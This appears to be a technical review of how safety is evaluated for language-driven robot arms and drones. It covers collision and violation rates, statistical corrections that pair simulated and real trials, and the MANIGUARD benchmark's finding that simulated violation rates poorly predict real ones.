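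Speed limits reduce the damage a collision can do, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A 1.7 kg drone has 13.6 joules of kinetic energy at 4 m/s but only 0.3 joules at 0.6 m/s. A slower robot also has more time to react, so the simulated runs need the same limit. The measured collision rate may not hold at higher speeds.

The tester should write the **stopping rules** before the first trial. A trial might end at the first forbidden contact, at a time limit, or when the operator presses the emergency stop. Operator stops are hard to score because the robot might have turned away by itself. If 100 trials contain six collisions and four operator stops, the collision rate without the operator would have been between 6% and 10%, and the tester should report both figures. Simulated runs must end under the same rules. SafeLIBERO lets a rollout continue after a collision,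 so its success rates aren't comparable with those from hardware trials that end at first contact.

**Near misses** need a fixed definition too, such as any pass within 2 cm of the mug. Motion-capture cameras can measure the distance, or someone can judge it from video without knowing which policy was running. Near misses are usually more common than collisions, so they can reveal a problem in a short test. A policy with eight near misses and no collisions in 20 trials is more worrying than one with neither.

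### Drones that follow instructions

*OnFly* (Zheng, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flies to a place named in a written instruction. A vision-language model marks the next target as a point in the camera image and checks every two seconds whether the drone has arrived or lost its way. A separate planning program, which doesn't read the instruction, uses depth readings to find a path around obstacles.

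OnFly's simulated benchmark has 150 tasks in ten scenes, with three flights per task, and each flight ends if the drone hits something. The full system succeeded in 67.8% of flights and collided in 2.7%. Without its obstacle-avoidance planner, it collided in 37.5%. Adding such a planner to a rival system cut that system's collision rate from 42.7% to 4.7%. Replacing OnFly's language model with one half the size lowered success to 43.4% but left the collision rate almost unchanged at 2.6%. The planner therefore prevents most collisions, so a hardware test of unseen obstacles should concentrate on the planner and its depth camera.

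Zheng and colleagues demonstrate four tasks on a real quadrotor with the same 0.6 m/s speed limit. The tasks include following a pedestrian and flying over a railing to a second-floor platform. They don't report a success or collision rate for these flights. Even if the drone flew each task once without touching anything, its true collision rate could be as high as 53%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted their hardware trials in *Grounded Vision-Language Navigation for UAVs with Open-Vocabulary Goal Understanding*. Their system, VLFly, uses one colour camera and no depth sensor. A language model rewrites the instruction as a short description, a second model picks the photograph that best matches it from a collection, and a navigation model based on ViNT, which was originally built for ground robots, steers the drone towards the place in the photograph.

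Zhang and colleagues tested VLFly with two kinds of instruction, each on 20 indoor flights among boxes of various colours and textures and 20 outdoor flights. VLFly succeeded 83% of the time when the instruction named the target, such as a blue backpack, and 70% when the instruction described it indirectly, as in "fly where a student can keep textbooks". With 40 flights of each kind, the 95% intervals are about 67% to 93% and 53% to 83%, so the difference could be due to chance. Some flights failed because the drone went to the wrong object, and the researchers don't count collisions separately.

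VLFly's success rates in simulation were similar, between 77% and 86% depending on the scene. But the simulated flights used different scenes and left out the instructions, so the similarity is weak evidence that the simulator was accurate.

In *WorldVLN*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language-driven drone policy entirely in simulation. The policy predicts how the camera's view will change over the next few moments and converts the prediction into movements. It succeeded in about 79% of tasks on an outdoor simulated benchmark and 42% on an indoor one. Zhao and colleagues also show two flights on a real drone, one in a motion-capture arena and one outdoors, which they describe as representative, but they don't give the number of attempts. The flights show that the policy can control a real drone, but not how often it collides with obstacles.

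*π, But Make It Fly* (Tucker, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of hardware trials, 460 experiments in which π0 was adapted to control a drone with a gripper. After training on flights by human pilots, the drone succeeded in 81% of navigation trials. Adding 50 synthetic flights, made in Gaussian-splatting copies of real scenes, raised this to 100%. The drone picked up and placed objects successfully in 23% of trials, or 50% after the researchers added a correction for the object's weight. Each rate is based on only some of the 460 experiments, which cover several tasks and versions of the policy. The drone also got its position from a motion-capture system, which few workplaces could provide.

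Tucker and colleagues discuss two other language-driven drones, SINGER and GRaD-Nav++. SINGER learned from synthetic flights in Gaussian-splatting scenes. GRaD-Nav++ trained in similar scenes with a differentiable simulator, which also calculates how a small change in the controls would alter the flight. Tucker and colleagues consider both drones' transfer to real flight impressive, but give no trial counts or collision rates.

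### Drones and wheeled robots that don't take language

Some of the obstacle trials with better counts test policies that don't use language. Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, tested a drone that receives depth images and the direction and distance of its goal. It trained only among spheres, cylinders and boxes, so trees were unseen obstacles. It reached the goal without a collision in 86% of 1,350 simulated flights through 11 unfamiliar environments. The failures include collisions and flights that ran out of time.

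In hardware tests, the drone made 15 flights in an outdoor arena and five in a forest, covering 589 m at up to 4 m/s without a collision. With no collisions in 20 flights, the true collision rate could be as high as 13.9% per flight at 95% confidence. For the forest flights alone, which covered almost half the distance, the upper limit is 45%. If collisions are equally likely at every point along the way, the rate could be as high as one every 197 m at the same confidence level.

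The simulated environments included a maze-like mine where the drone often failed, and the real flights took place elsewhere, so these results don't mean that the drone is safer outdoors than in simulation. To measure the sim-to-real gap, Lee and colleagues would have needed simulated copies of the arena and the forest.

In the hardware tests, the real drone needed about 15% more thrust to hover than its model predicted, a difference that could have caused crashes. A version of the policy trained with normal gravity quickly lost height. Another version, trained with gravity that varied at random between flights, had learned to adjust its thrust and was able to hover.

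*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) reports how close a drone came to obstacles as well as how often it hit them. The policy receives the exact position and size of every obstacle, with no language or camera images, so the test shows whether the drone can steer around obstacles but not whether it can detect them. The simulated obstacles are upright cylinders, and a collision means the drone's centre of mass enters one.

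In 10,240 simulated flights, the drone always reached its goal and collided in 0.44% of flights. In 5% of flights, its centre came within 1.8 cm of a cylinder or went inside it. A real drone's rotors extend more than 1.8 cm from its centre, so the tester should enlarge the simulated cylinders by the drone's radius. When the researchers used eight cylinders instead of four and placed them closer together, the drone reached its goal in 99.0% of 2,112 flights, but it went at least 19 cm inside a cylinder in 5% of the flights.

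Success rates are especially misleading here because the simulated cylinders don't stop the drone. One version of the policy, trained with a fixed collision penalty, reached its goal in every flight but went through a cylinder in 99.23% of them.

Tan and colleagues then ran the main policy in Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed flight physics. Across 100 flights, the deepest intrusion into a cylinder averaged 18.8 mm, compared with 0.1 mm in the original simulator, and the worst was 97 mm. They repeated a tenth of these cases on a real quadrotor, and it stayed clear of the cylinders every time.

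On a more crowded course, the real drone flew 12 legs in a row. It stayed clear of the obstacles on 11 and went 8 cm inside a cylinder on the other. This intrusion wasn't necessarily a crash, because the policy was avoiding virtual cylinders that physical objects only represented. One failure in 12 independent flights would be compatible with a true failure rate of 0.2% to 38%, and these legs were less informative than independent flights because they all went around the same obstacles. Adding a 10 cm margin to each obstacle would have covered this intrusion and the worst one in Gazebo.

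In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested ground robots among real obstacles that the robots had to detect themselves. They started with NoMaD, a navigation model that uses one colour camera and takes no language input. Their method estimates depth from the same images and turns NoMaD's planned path away from nearby surfaces. If the turn is sharp, the robot rotates on the spot before it moves forward.

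The researchers put ten unfamiliar plastic boxes in a 3.5 by 2.8 m area and limited the robots to 0.2 m/s. Each robot explored until it hit something or had travelled 30 m. The table gives the average distance over 20 trials for each combination of robot and method.

| Robot | Camera's field of view | NoMaD alone | NoMaD with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | 170° | 2.02 m | 21.67 m |
| RoboMaster S1 | 120° | 2.91 m | 8.52 m |
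| TurtleBot 4 | 89.5° | 1.39 m | 4.55 m |

CARE helped all three robots, and those with wider-angle cameras travelled further with it. But the RoboMaster and the TurtleBot still averaged less than 10 m. LoCoBot's true average may be higher than reported, because any trial that reached the 30 m limit would otherwise have continued.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues ran each combination of robot and method along a 24 m corridor with ten arrangements of boxes. They report that CARE reduced collisions by up to 100%, which is the result for the best combination, not the average.

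### Correcting many simulated runs with a few paired trials

Suppose the arm in the carrot test hits the mug in 4% of 5,000 simulated runs. The tester draws another 100 scenes at random from the same distribution and runs each one once in simulation and once on the robot. The arm hits the mug in five of the simulated runs and 11 of the real ones. In these scenes the simulator's collision rate was 6 percentage points too low, so the tester adds 6 points to the original 4% and gets an estimate of 10%.

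With $N$ simulated runs and $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (R_j - S'_j).$$

Here $S_i$ equals 1 if simulated run $i$ has a collision and 0 otherwise, and $R_j$ and $S'_j$ record the same for the real and simulated halves of pair $j$. The averages of $S_i$ and $S'_j$ have the same expected value, so they cancel on average, and the expected value of $\hat{p}$ is the real collision rate. This holds even if the simulator is very inaccurate, but only if the paired scenes are a fair sample. If the tester picked the 100 scenes that looked most dangerous, the 6-point correction wouldn't apply to the other 5,000.

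The same calculation can start from the hardware result, an 11% collision rate in the real trials. The simulated collision rate was 5% in the paired scenes but 4% in the large test, which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly harder than average. The method therefore subtracts one percentage point from the real rate, giving an estimate of 10%.

### When the correction makes the estimate worse

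The correction adds random error of its own. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations of a single real and a single simulated result, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two halves of a pair. The average of the large simulated test has variance $\sigma_S^2/N$. The difference within one pair has variance $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\sigma_R\sigma_S$, and averaging over $n$ pairs divides this by $n$. The large test and the pairs use separate runs, so their variances add up:

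$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S}{n}.$$

Hardware trials alone have a variance of $\sigma_R^2/n$. The correction is more precise than that only if

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_S}{2\sigma_R}\left(1 + \frac{n}{N}\right).$$

When the pairs are uncorrelated, $\rho = 0$ and the variance is $\sigma_R^2/n + \sigma_S^2(1/n + 1/N)$, which is larger than $\sigma_R^2/n$. The simulated results then contain no information about which real scenes are hard, so including them only adds noise. The tester would do better to report the hardware result alone.

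In the example, the correlation depends on how many of the five simulated collisions happened in scenes where the real arm also hit the mug. The estimate is 10% in every row of the next table, but its standard error (the typical size of its random error) varies. For the 100 hardware trials alone, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points.

| Simulated collisions that also happened on the robot | $\rho$ | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
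|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.65 | 2.4 points |
| 3 of 5 | 0.36 | 3.1 points |
| 1 of 5 | 0.07 | 3.7 points |
| 0 of 5 | −0.08 | 4.0 points |

The simulator helps only if at least three of the five match. A high correlation between policies, such as the $r$ of 0.9 that some simulators achieve, doesn't guarantee this, because $r$ compares the average scores of several policies, whereas $\rho$ compares one policy's results scene by scene.

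### Weighting the simulator

The tester can avoid the loss of precision by giving the simulator a weight $w$:

$$\hat{p}_w = \bar{R} + w\,(\bar{S}_N - \bar{S}_n),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the real collision rate in the pairs, and $\bar{S}_N$ and $\bar{S}_n$ are the simulated rates in the large test and in the pairs. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. The best weight and the resulting variance are

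$$w^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_{w^*}) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right).$$

If the paired results are uncorrelated, the best weight is 0. The share of hardware trials that the method saves is $\rho^2 N/(N+n)$. At $\rho = 0.65$, that is about 42%, so the 100 pairs are as informative as about 170 hardware trials alone. At $\rho = 0.3$, it is only 9%. In practice the tester has to estimate the weight, and using the same few pairs to do so slightly biases the result and makes its standard error too small. Estimating the weight from a separate set of pilot trials avoids this.

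More simulated runs barely help once $N$ is much larger than $n$. In the top row of the table, the 5,000 simulated runs account for only about 1% of the variance, so running 5 million would make almost no difference. Adding pairs or raising $\rho$ would help more. One easy way to raise $\rho$ is to run each paired scene ten times in simulation and use the average, because a policy that varies from run to run can hit the mug in one run and miss it in the next.

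SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), applies this kind of correction to robot arms. The paper reports that it saved roughly 20 to 25% of the hardware effort needed for similarly precise bounds on a policy's performance. By the formula above, with a very large $N$, that saving corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.45 to 0.5. This estimate is rough because SureSim calculates its intervals with methods designed to remain valid for small samples. The saving also applies to estimates of task performance, and a simulator that predicts task failures may be worse at predicting collisions.

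### When no robot hits anything

The standard error formula understates the uncertainty when the pairs contain no collisions. Suppose the 20 clean outdoor flights had 20 simulated copies, also clean, and a large simulated test gave a collision rate of 0.44% over 10,240 flights. Every difference between the real and simulated results would be zero, so the corrected estimate would be 0.44%, with a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points. But the 20 real flights would still be consistent with a collision rate as high as 13.9%, and the tester should report that limit. The corrected estimate can also be negative. If the arm in the carrot test had hit the mug in none of the 100 real trials and five of the simulated ones, the corrected rate would be −1%.

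Distances are more useful than collision counts in such cases. If a real drone regularly passes obstacles 2 cm closer than its simulated copy, 20 flights may be enough to show it, even without a collision. The tester can then subtract 2 cm from every simulated distance and recount the collisions. In the simulation by Tan and colleagues, a shift of 1.8 cm would raise the collision rate from 0.44% to 5%, and the average intrusion in Gazebo was about that much deeper. This correction works only if the shift is the same in every scene, so the tester should check it in some of the tightest ones.

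## When a good simulated result misleads about physical safety

Most comparisons between simulators and robots measure task success, so they can't show whether a simulator predicts unsafe behaviour. *MANIGUARD* also compares violation rates, the shares of rollouts that broke a stated safety rule. Success rates in simulation agreed closely with those on a real robot, but violation rates in simulation were almost unrelated to those on the robot.

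### Two hundred household tasks with separate safety scores

The benchmark has 200 tabletop tasks for a Franka arm, divided into six groups. It runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and includes liquids as well as solid objects. Each task has a goal and a separate safety rule, so a rollout can satisfy either one without the other.

| Group | Tasks | What the robot has to do | What breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
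| Clutter | 55 | Take an object out of crowded tableware | Anything tips or falls, or a liquid spills |
| Cabinet | 35 | Put an object in a drawer and close it | The object or an obstacle tips or falls |
| Lid | 30 | Cap a container, then move it | The container leaves the table uncapped, or falls |
| Stack | 28 | Unstack objects in order | Anything topples or falls |
| Jar | 26 | Close a jar, then carry it | The jar leaves the table open, tips or falls |
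| Dusty | 26 | Clean a container, then pour food into it | The robot touches the food, or the food falls |

An object counts as fallen when it reaches the floor, and as tipped when it leans by more than a set angle, which is 45 degrees in most clutter and cabinet tasks but 15 degrees for a container of liquid. Liquid counts as spilled when more than 15% of it has left the container. As in *SafeManip*, software checks the rules throughout the rollout. A violation doesn't end the rollout, so the robot can still finish the task afterwards.

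Every task has an original version and four altered ones, each with a single change: the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects, or the room. The researchers ran seven policies three times in each of the resulting 1,000 scenarios, and further experiments brought the total to more than 23,000 rollouts. Three policies were off-the-shelf versions of π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA. The other four were fine-tuned versions of those models and of GR00T N1.6. The fine-tuning used 40 simulated demonstrations per task, all of which reached the goal without breaking the rule.

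In the original scenes, no off-the-shelf policy completed more than 0.3% of its rollouts safely. After fine-tuning, the safe-success rate was 29.8% for π0.5, 27.0% for π0, 15.5% for GR00T N1.6 and 7.5% for SmolVLA. On the cabinet and dusty tasks, the rate remained below 2% for every policy.

Between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successes broke a safety rule. The clutter tasks kept those figures much lower than they would otherwise have been, because they supplied roughly 70% or more of the successes and no policy broke a rule in them. In the other five groups, the share of successes with a violation was 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T N1.6 and 92% for SmolVLA, although SmolVLA had only 13 successes there.

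Small changes to the scene also lowered the rate of safe success. π0.5's rate fell from 29.8% to 23.7% when the target had a new colour and to 21.8% in a different room. SmolVLA was more sensitive to wording, and its rate fell from 7.5% to 0.5% when the instruction was rephrased.

### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

The off-the-shelf policies broke no rule in 78% to 83% of their rollouts in the original scenes, but in many of those rollouts the arm never touched a task object, so it had little opportunity to knock anything over. Counting rule violations alone misses this and makes the policies look about as safe as the best fine-tuned ones, or safer.

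The researchers call a rollout "engaged" once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. They count violations only from that point on, so

$$\text{violation rate} = \text{engagement rate} \times \text{violation rate once engaged}.$$

For off-the-shelf π0.5, this is $0.413 \times 0.540 \approx 0.223$, or 22.3%. The table gives the percentages for all seven policies in the original scenes.

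| Policy | Engagement | Violations once engaged | Violations overall | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, off the shelf | 41.3 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 83.7 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| π0, off the shelf | 56.3 | 29.6 | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 27.0 |
| SmolVLA, off the shelf | 33.0 | 51.2 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 7.5 |
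| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 87.0 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 15.5 |

Fine-tuning made π0 less likely to break a rule once it engaged, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it engaged far more often. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that fine-tuning had made π0 worse at following rules.

The violation rate among engaged rollouts can also mislead, because it depends on which tasks the policy engages with. SmolVLA's rate fell from 51.2% to 42.1% after fine-tuning, but a larger share of its engaged rollouts were then on clutter tasks, where violations never occurred. Without those tasks, its rate fell only from 61% to 58%. π0.5 did improve on the non-clutter tasks, where its rate fell from 61% to 29%.

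Testers can expose this problem by including a policy that keeps the arm still. Its violation rate and safe-success rate will both be zero, so any measure that ranks it first favors inaction. In the carrot test, touching the carrot is a poor definition of engagement because the arm could hit the mug on the way there. The tester could instead count the rollouts in which the arm comes within 10 cm of the mug and report their collision rate separately.

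### More demonstrations and written safety rules

The researchers also tested whether more training data would make π0.5 safer, using 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. In the clutter tasks, safe success rose from 63.6% with eight demonstrations to 80.0% with 40. In the cabinet tasks, safe success was 1.0%, 3.8%, 1.0% and 0% for the four amounts, and the violation rate stayed between 30% and 42%. The researchers suggest that the cabinet tasks may need different data, such as recoveries from near failures, since every demonstration in the set went well.

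Another experiment added the safety rule to the instruction in both training and testing. For the jar tasks, the rule was to keep the jar on the table until it was closed. π0.5's violation rate once engaged fell from 39% to 26%, but its safe-success rate fell slightly, from 27% to 24%. In the stack tasks, the violation rate once engaged rose from 30% to 38% with the rule. There were only 26 jar tasks and 28 stack tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results give a tester no reason to assume that a policy will obey a rule like "don't touch the mug", even after training with such rules.

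### Twelve comparisons with a real robot

For the hardware comparison, the researchers tested the three best fine-tuned policies on one clutter task and a shortened cabinet task that ended once the drawer was open and its path clear. Each policy had 30 rollouts per task in the familiar scene and 30 in altered scenes, half with a recoloured target and half with moved objects. This gives twelve combinations of policy, task and scene type, with 360 rollouts in simulation and 360 on the robot. Each cell in the table gives the number out of 30 in simulation, then on the robot.

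| Scene | Policy | Successes, safe or not | Rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | π0.5 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| | π0 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, altered | π0.5 | 18 / 27 | 0 / 17 |
| | π0 | 15 / 18 | 0 / 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 / 4 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar | π0.5 | 13 / 16 | 6 / 4 |
| | π0 | 9 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 21 |
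| Cabinet, altered | π0.5 | 8 / 5 | 4 / 19 |
| | π0 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 3 | 9 / 4 |
| Total out of 360 | | 131 / 134 | 46 / 123 |

The overall success rates were almost identical, at 36% in simulation and 37% on the robot. Across the twelve combinations, simulated and real success had a correlation of $r = 0.91$. The correlation was also high within each task, at 0.87 for the clutter task and 0.92 for the cabinet task, so it isn't explained by combining an easy task with a hard one. For safe success, $r$ was 0.88.

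The violation rate was 13% in simulation and 34% on the robot, and the correlation between simulated and real violation rates was only $r = 0.09$. All six simulated clutter results are zero, but they did not produce the low correlation, because $r$ for the six cabinet results alone is about 0.02. Both estimates are imprecise. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.63 for all twelve points and from about −0.8 to 0.8 for the six cabinet points, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

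The clutter counts are stronger evidence of a problem than the correlation. In the altered clutter scenes, the policies broke the rule in none of 90 simulated rollouts but in 53 of 90 real ones. π0.5 succeeded in 27 of its 30 real rollouts there, more than in simulation, but broke the rule in 14 of those successes, so the policies weren't simply lost in an unfamiliar scene.

The comparison doesn't show why the simulator missed these violations. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, so the real objects may have been easier to knock over. The simulator also has a grasping aid whose setting varies between task groups. If it was on for the clutter tasks, it may have prevented drops that happen with a real gripper.

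The scoring differed too. Software evaluated the simulated rollouts from exact positions, while the robot's operator judged the real ones by eye. An operator might count a cup that rocks and settles as a violation, but the software would count it only if the cup leaned past the limit. To test this, the researchers could have the operator score videos of the simulated rollouts without seeing the software's results. If the operator also found no violations, scoring could not explain the gap.

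The hardware trials repeated one physical scene many times for each task, varying the target's colour or the objects' positions. They therefore show that the simulator can be badly wrong about violations, but not how large the error would be in an average kitchen.

### A correct ranking with the wrong rates

Simulation ranked the three policies by safe success in the same order as the robot in all four types of scene. A developer who used it to choose a policy would have correctly picked π0.5. But simulation did not predict how often π0.5 would commit violations in altered clutter, where its rate was 0% in simulation and 57% on the robot.

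The simulator didn't rank the policies reliably by violation rate. In the altered cabinet scenes, it reversed the order completely. GR00T N1.6 had the most violations in simulation but the fewest on the robot, where it failed without a violation in 25 of 30 rollouts. The policy may have seldom touched anything in those rollouts, which could also explain this result, but the researchers don't report engagement on the robot.

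The real violation rates were on average 21 percentage points higher than the simulated ones, but the difference for a single combination ranged from 17 points lower to 67 points higher, so adding a fixed correction to the simulated rates wouldn't work.

The choice of scenes for the hardware check also matters. In familiar clutter, neither π0.5 nor π0 broke the rule in 60 real rollouts, which matched the simulator's result. In the altered scenes, the same two policies broke it in 37 of 60. A check limited to familiar clutter would have missed these violations, so paired trials need to cover the full range of scenes in which the robot will work.

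### Harm that depends on force

None of the benchmark's rules limits force. An arm could crush a paper cup in its gripper or press a glass hard against the object next to it, and the rollout would still pass if everything stayed upright. A test that records only positions will miss any harm that doesn't move an object far enough.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of safety research on robot arms, describe several ways to score force. One system they cite fails a trial if the force stays above 30 N for three steps in a row. Another measure is the share of contact time that exceeds a chosen limit:

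$$\rho_{\text{over}} = \frac{\text{contact time at or above the force limit}}{\text{total contact time}}.$$

If the arm presses on a mug for 3 seconds and exceeds the limit for 0.6 seconds, $\rho_{\text{over}} = 0.2$.

Both measures can miss a short, hard blow. Suppose the arm hits the mug with 200 N for 2 milliseconds during those 3 seconds of otherwise gentle contact. If the sensor takes a reading every 10 milliseconds, at most one of the 300 readings exceeds the limit, and $\rho_{\text{over}}$ is no more than about 0.003. Kim and colleagues therefore want tests to report the maximum force and the impulse (force multiplied by time) as well as the time spent above a limit.

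Adding a force limit to the simulated test helps only if the simulated forces are realistic, and the same knock can produce very different forces depending on the physics engine's settings. To check the forces, the tester can put a force sensor in a dummy mug and have the real robot hit it at several speeds. If the sensor reads 80 N where the simulator calculated 20 N, passing a 30 N limit in simulation doesn't show that the real robot would stay under it.

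### Rare failures and missing hazards

Even in a perfect simulator, a short test can miss a rare failure. Fine-tuned π0.5 broke the rule in two of its 90 rollouts on the original lid tasks. A policy with a true violation rate of 2 in 90 has roughly an even chance of completing 30 independent rollouts without a violation. After 30 clean rollouts, the tester should therefore report the upper bound on the violation rate, 9.5%, alongside the observed rate of zero.

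That bound applies to the simulator, and running more simulated rollouts can't correct the simulator's errors. In the main experiments, the three policies later tested on hardware completed 2,475 simulated clutter rollouts without a violation. If those rollouts were independent, the upper bound on the simulated violation rate would be about 0.12%. On the robot, the same policies broke the clutter rule in 57 of 180 rollouts, or 32%.

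A hazard can be missing from the rules as well as from the simulated scene. *MANIGUARD* acknowledges that a rollout counts as "safe" if it breaks none of the written rules. None of the six rules mentions a person's hand. The cabinet rule covers only the object to be stored and the obstacle, so a rollout still counts as safe if the arm hits the cabinet frame hard enough to bend a gripper finger.

Testers can look for such gaps by deliberately causing accidents in the simulator. They would list the hazards in the real workplace, such as a glass beside the bowl, a loose cable or somebody reaching across the table, then script the simulated arm to hit each one and check whether the software records a violation. If the arm passes through the cable, or the glass falls without triggering a rule, a clean result is not evidence that the policy avoids that hazard.

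The same method could help explain the clutter results. The tester would have both the simulated and the real arm push a cup at the same height and speed, without a policy. If the real cup tips over and the simulated one slides, the problem is in the simulated physics. If both tip over but only the operator counts the tip, the problem is in the scoring.

### Policies tuned in the test simulator

The researchers fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations from the same simulator and the same 200 tasks that they used for testing. They also used the same software to select the demonstrations and score the tests. Some of the improvement in safe success may therefore come from learning how objects behave in this simulator, including its errors. Such gains can disappear on a real robot, as with SimFoundry's rubbish-clearing policy, which succeeded in 97% of simulated rollouts but never on the robot.

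A policy can learn to rely on a simulator's errors without anyone intending it. Suppose the simulated mug has too much friction with the table, so it barely moves when the robot's forearm brushes it. A policy trained by trial and error, with a penalty for moving the mug, could learn to brush past it because doing so brings little penalty. On a real table, the mug would slide. Developers can cause a similar problem by testing many versions of a policy in one simulator and keeping the one that scores best, because that version may be the one that benefits most from the simulator's errors.

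The hardware trials didn't include the off-the-shelf policies, so they can't show whether fine-tuning made the real robot safer. A direct check would be to test a policy before and after fine-tuning, in simulation and on the robot. If the violation rate once engaged falls from 50% to 20% in simulation but only from 50% to 45% on the robot, most of the apparent gain is specific to the simulator.

After training, the tester can vary the simulator's friction, masses and object collision geometry within realistic limits, or rebuild some scenes in another physics engine. If a small change in friction doubles the violation rate, the original score depended on a value that the tester probably doesn't know very accurately. This check costs less than hardware trials, but it doesn't replace them because it can't reveal an error that both simulators share.

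### What simulated failures are still good for

In the main experiments, the policies broke a rule in 4,639 of 21,000 simulated rollouts without damaging anything. The computing took 1,326 GPU-hours, or less than four minutes per rollout. On hardware, the same experiments would have left thousands of objects fallen, tipped or spilled, and someone would have had to clean up each time.

The software also records which rule the robot broke and when. SmolVLA usually broke a rule almost as soon as it touched something. In the stack tasks, half of fine-tuned π0.5's violations came more than a quarter of the way through the time between first contact and the end of the rollout. SmolVLA's early violations suggest a problem with how the arm approaches objects, while π0.5's later ones suggest a problem with how it handles them. A success rate or a verdict at the end of the rollout would not distinguish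 these problems.

Some of the unsafe behaviour seen in simulation also appeared on the real robot. In the cabinet task, GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked an object over and then opened the drawer in both settings. In familiar cabinet scenes, it broke the rule in 12 of 30 simulated rollouts and 21 of 30 real ones. The simulated rate was too low, but it was high enough to show that this policy was dangerous around the drawer, and a developer could have acted on that before risking any hardware.

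The researchers give examples of simulated failures that also occurred on the robot, but they don't count how many kinds did. A simulated violation is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because the robot's violations in the clutter task were not predicted by the simulation.

Replaying a simulated failure once may not be enough to investigate it, because the replay can differ from the original run. The researchers checked this by starting the same scenario twice from identical states with the same random seed. The first rendered images still differed in 39% of their pixels, and the rollouts ended at different times. To study a particular violation, a tester should save the robot's actions as well as the starting scene, so that the policy's response to slightly different images doesn't change what happens.

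### Simulated results as safety evidence

Kim and colleagues sort safety evidence into three kinds according to how much it can support.

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A proof that a rule holds in a stated model | Outside the model's assumptions |
| Statistical | A limit on the probability of failure | Outside the conditions that the data or model covers |
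| Empirical | The safety results observed in tested scenes | No guarantee for other scenes or rare cases |

By this classification, the benchmark's violation rates are empirical evidence. An upper bound from thousands of violation-free simulated rollouts is statistical evidence, but only about the simulated scenes. The safety filters tested on SafeLIBERO use a formal condition that assumes the filter has the obstacle's correct position. If a depth camera fails to detect a transparent drinking glass, the proof may still be correct for the model, but the robot can hit the glass.

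The review also distinguishes safety from robustness. A policy that still succeeds under new lighting is more robust, but this is evidence of safety only if the test connects the lighting to a hazard, for example by counting collisions. Many robustness benchmarks for VLAs measure only task success, so their scores are at best indirect evidence of safety.

Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the sim-to-real gap as a problem of safety evidence as well as performance. A policy might place objects as accurately on the real robot as in simulation but exceed a force limit, or a safety monitor might stop the arm too late. They also point out that some safety claims transfer better than others. A claim that a policy generally treats fragile objects carefully may carry over to a new robot more easily than a claim about contact, which depends on the gripper's softness, the touch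 sensors and the motors. They recommend stating when a safety claim needs to be validated again, such as after a change to the robot, its sensors, the policy or its training data.

The review organises other people's results and doesn't measure how often simulated safety claims fail on hardware. The twelve comparisons above are one such measurement, and they support the review's warning because success transferred well to hardware but the violation rate did not.

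Industrial safety standards apply to the machine and its surroundings, of which the policy is only one part. ISO 10218-1, the first part of the international robot safety standard, treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the complete application, including how a company integrates, commissions, operates and maintains the robot (ISO, 2025). In a factory, the same arm running the same policy could work behind a fence or beside people, and the hazards would differ. A collision rate from simulated tabletop scenes covers only a small part of such an application.

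Validas' *ISO 10218*, a guide from a company that sells help with compliance, describes an annex to the standard that contains 34 pages of recommended methods for verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that it is fit for its intended use. Much of this work concerns safety functions, such as an emergency stop, which a simulated test of the policy may not include.

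Part 1 doesn't apply to household products, service robots that the public can access, or airborne robots. It therefore wouldn't cover a kitchen robot that performs the benchmark's 200 tasks or a drone that follows spoken instructions.
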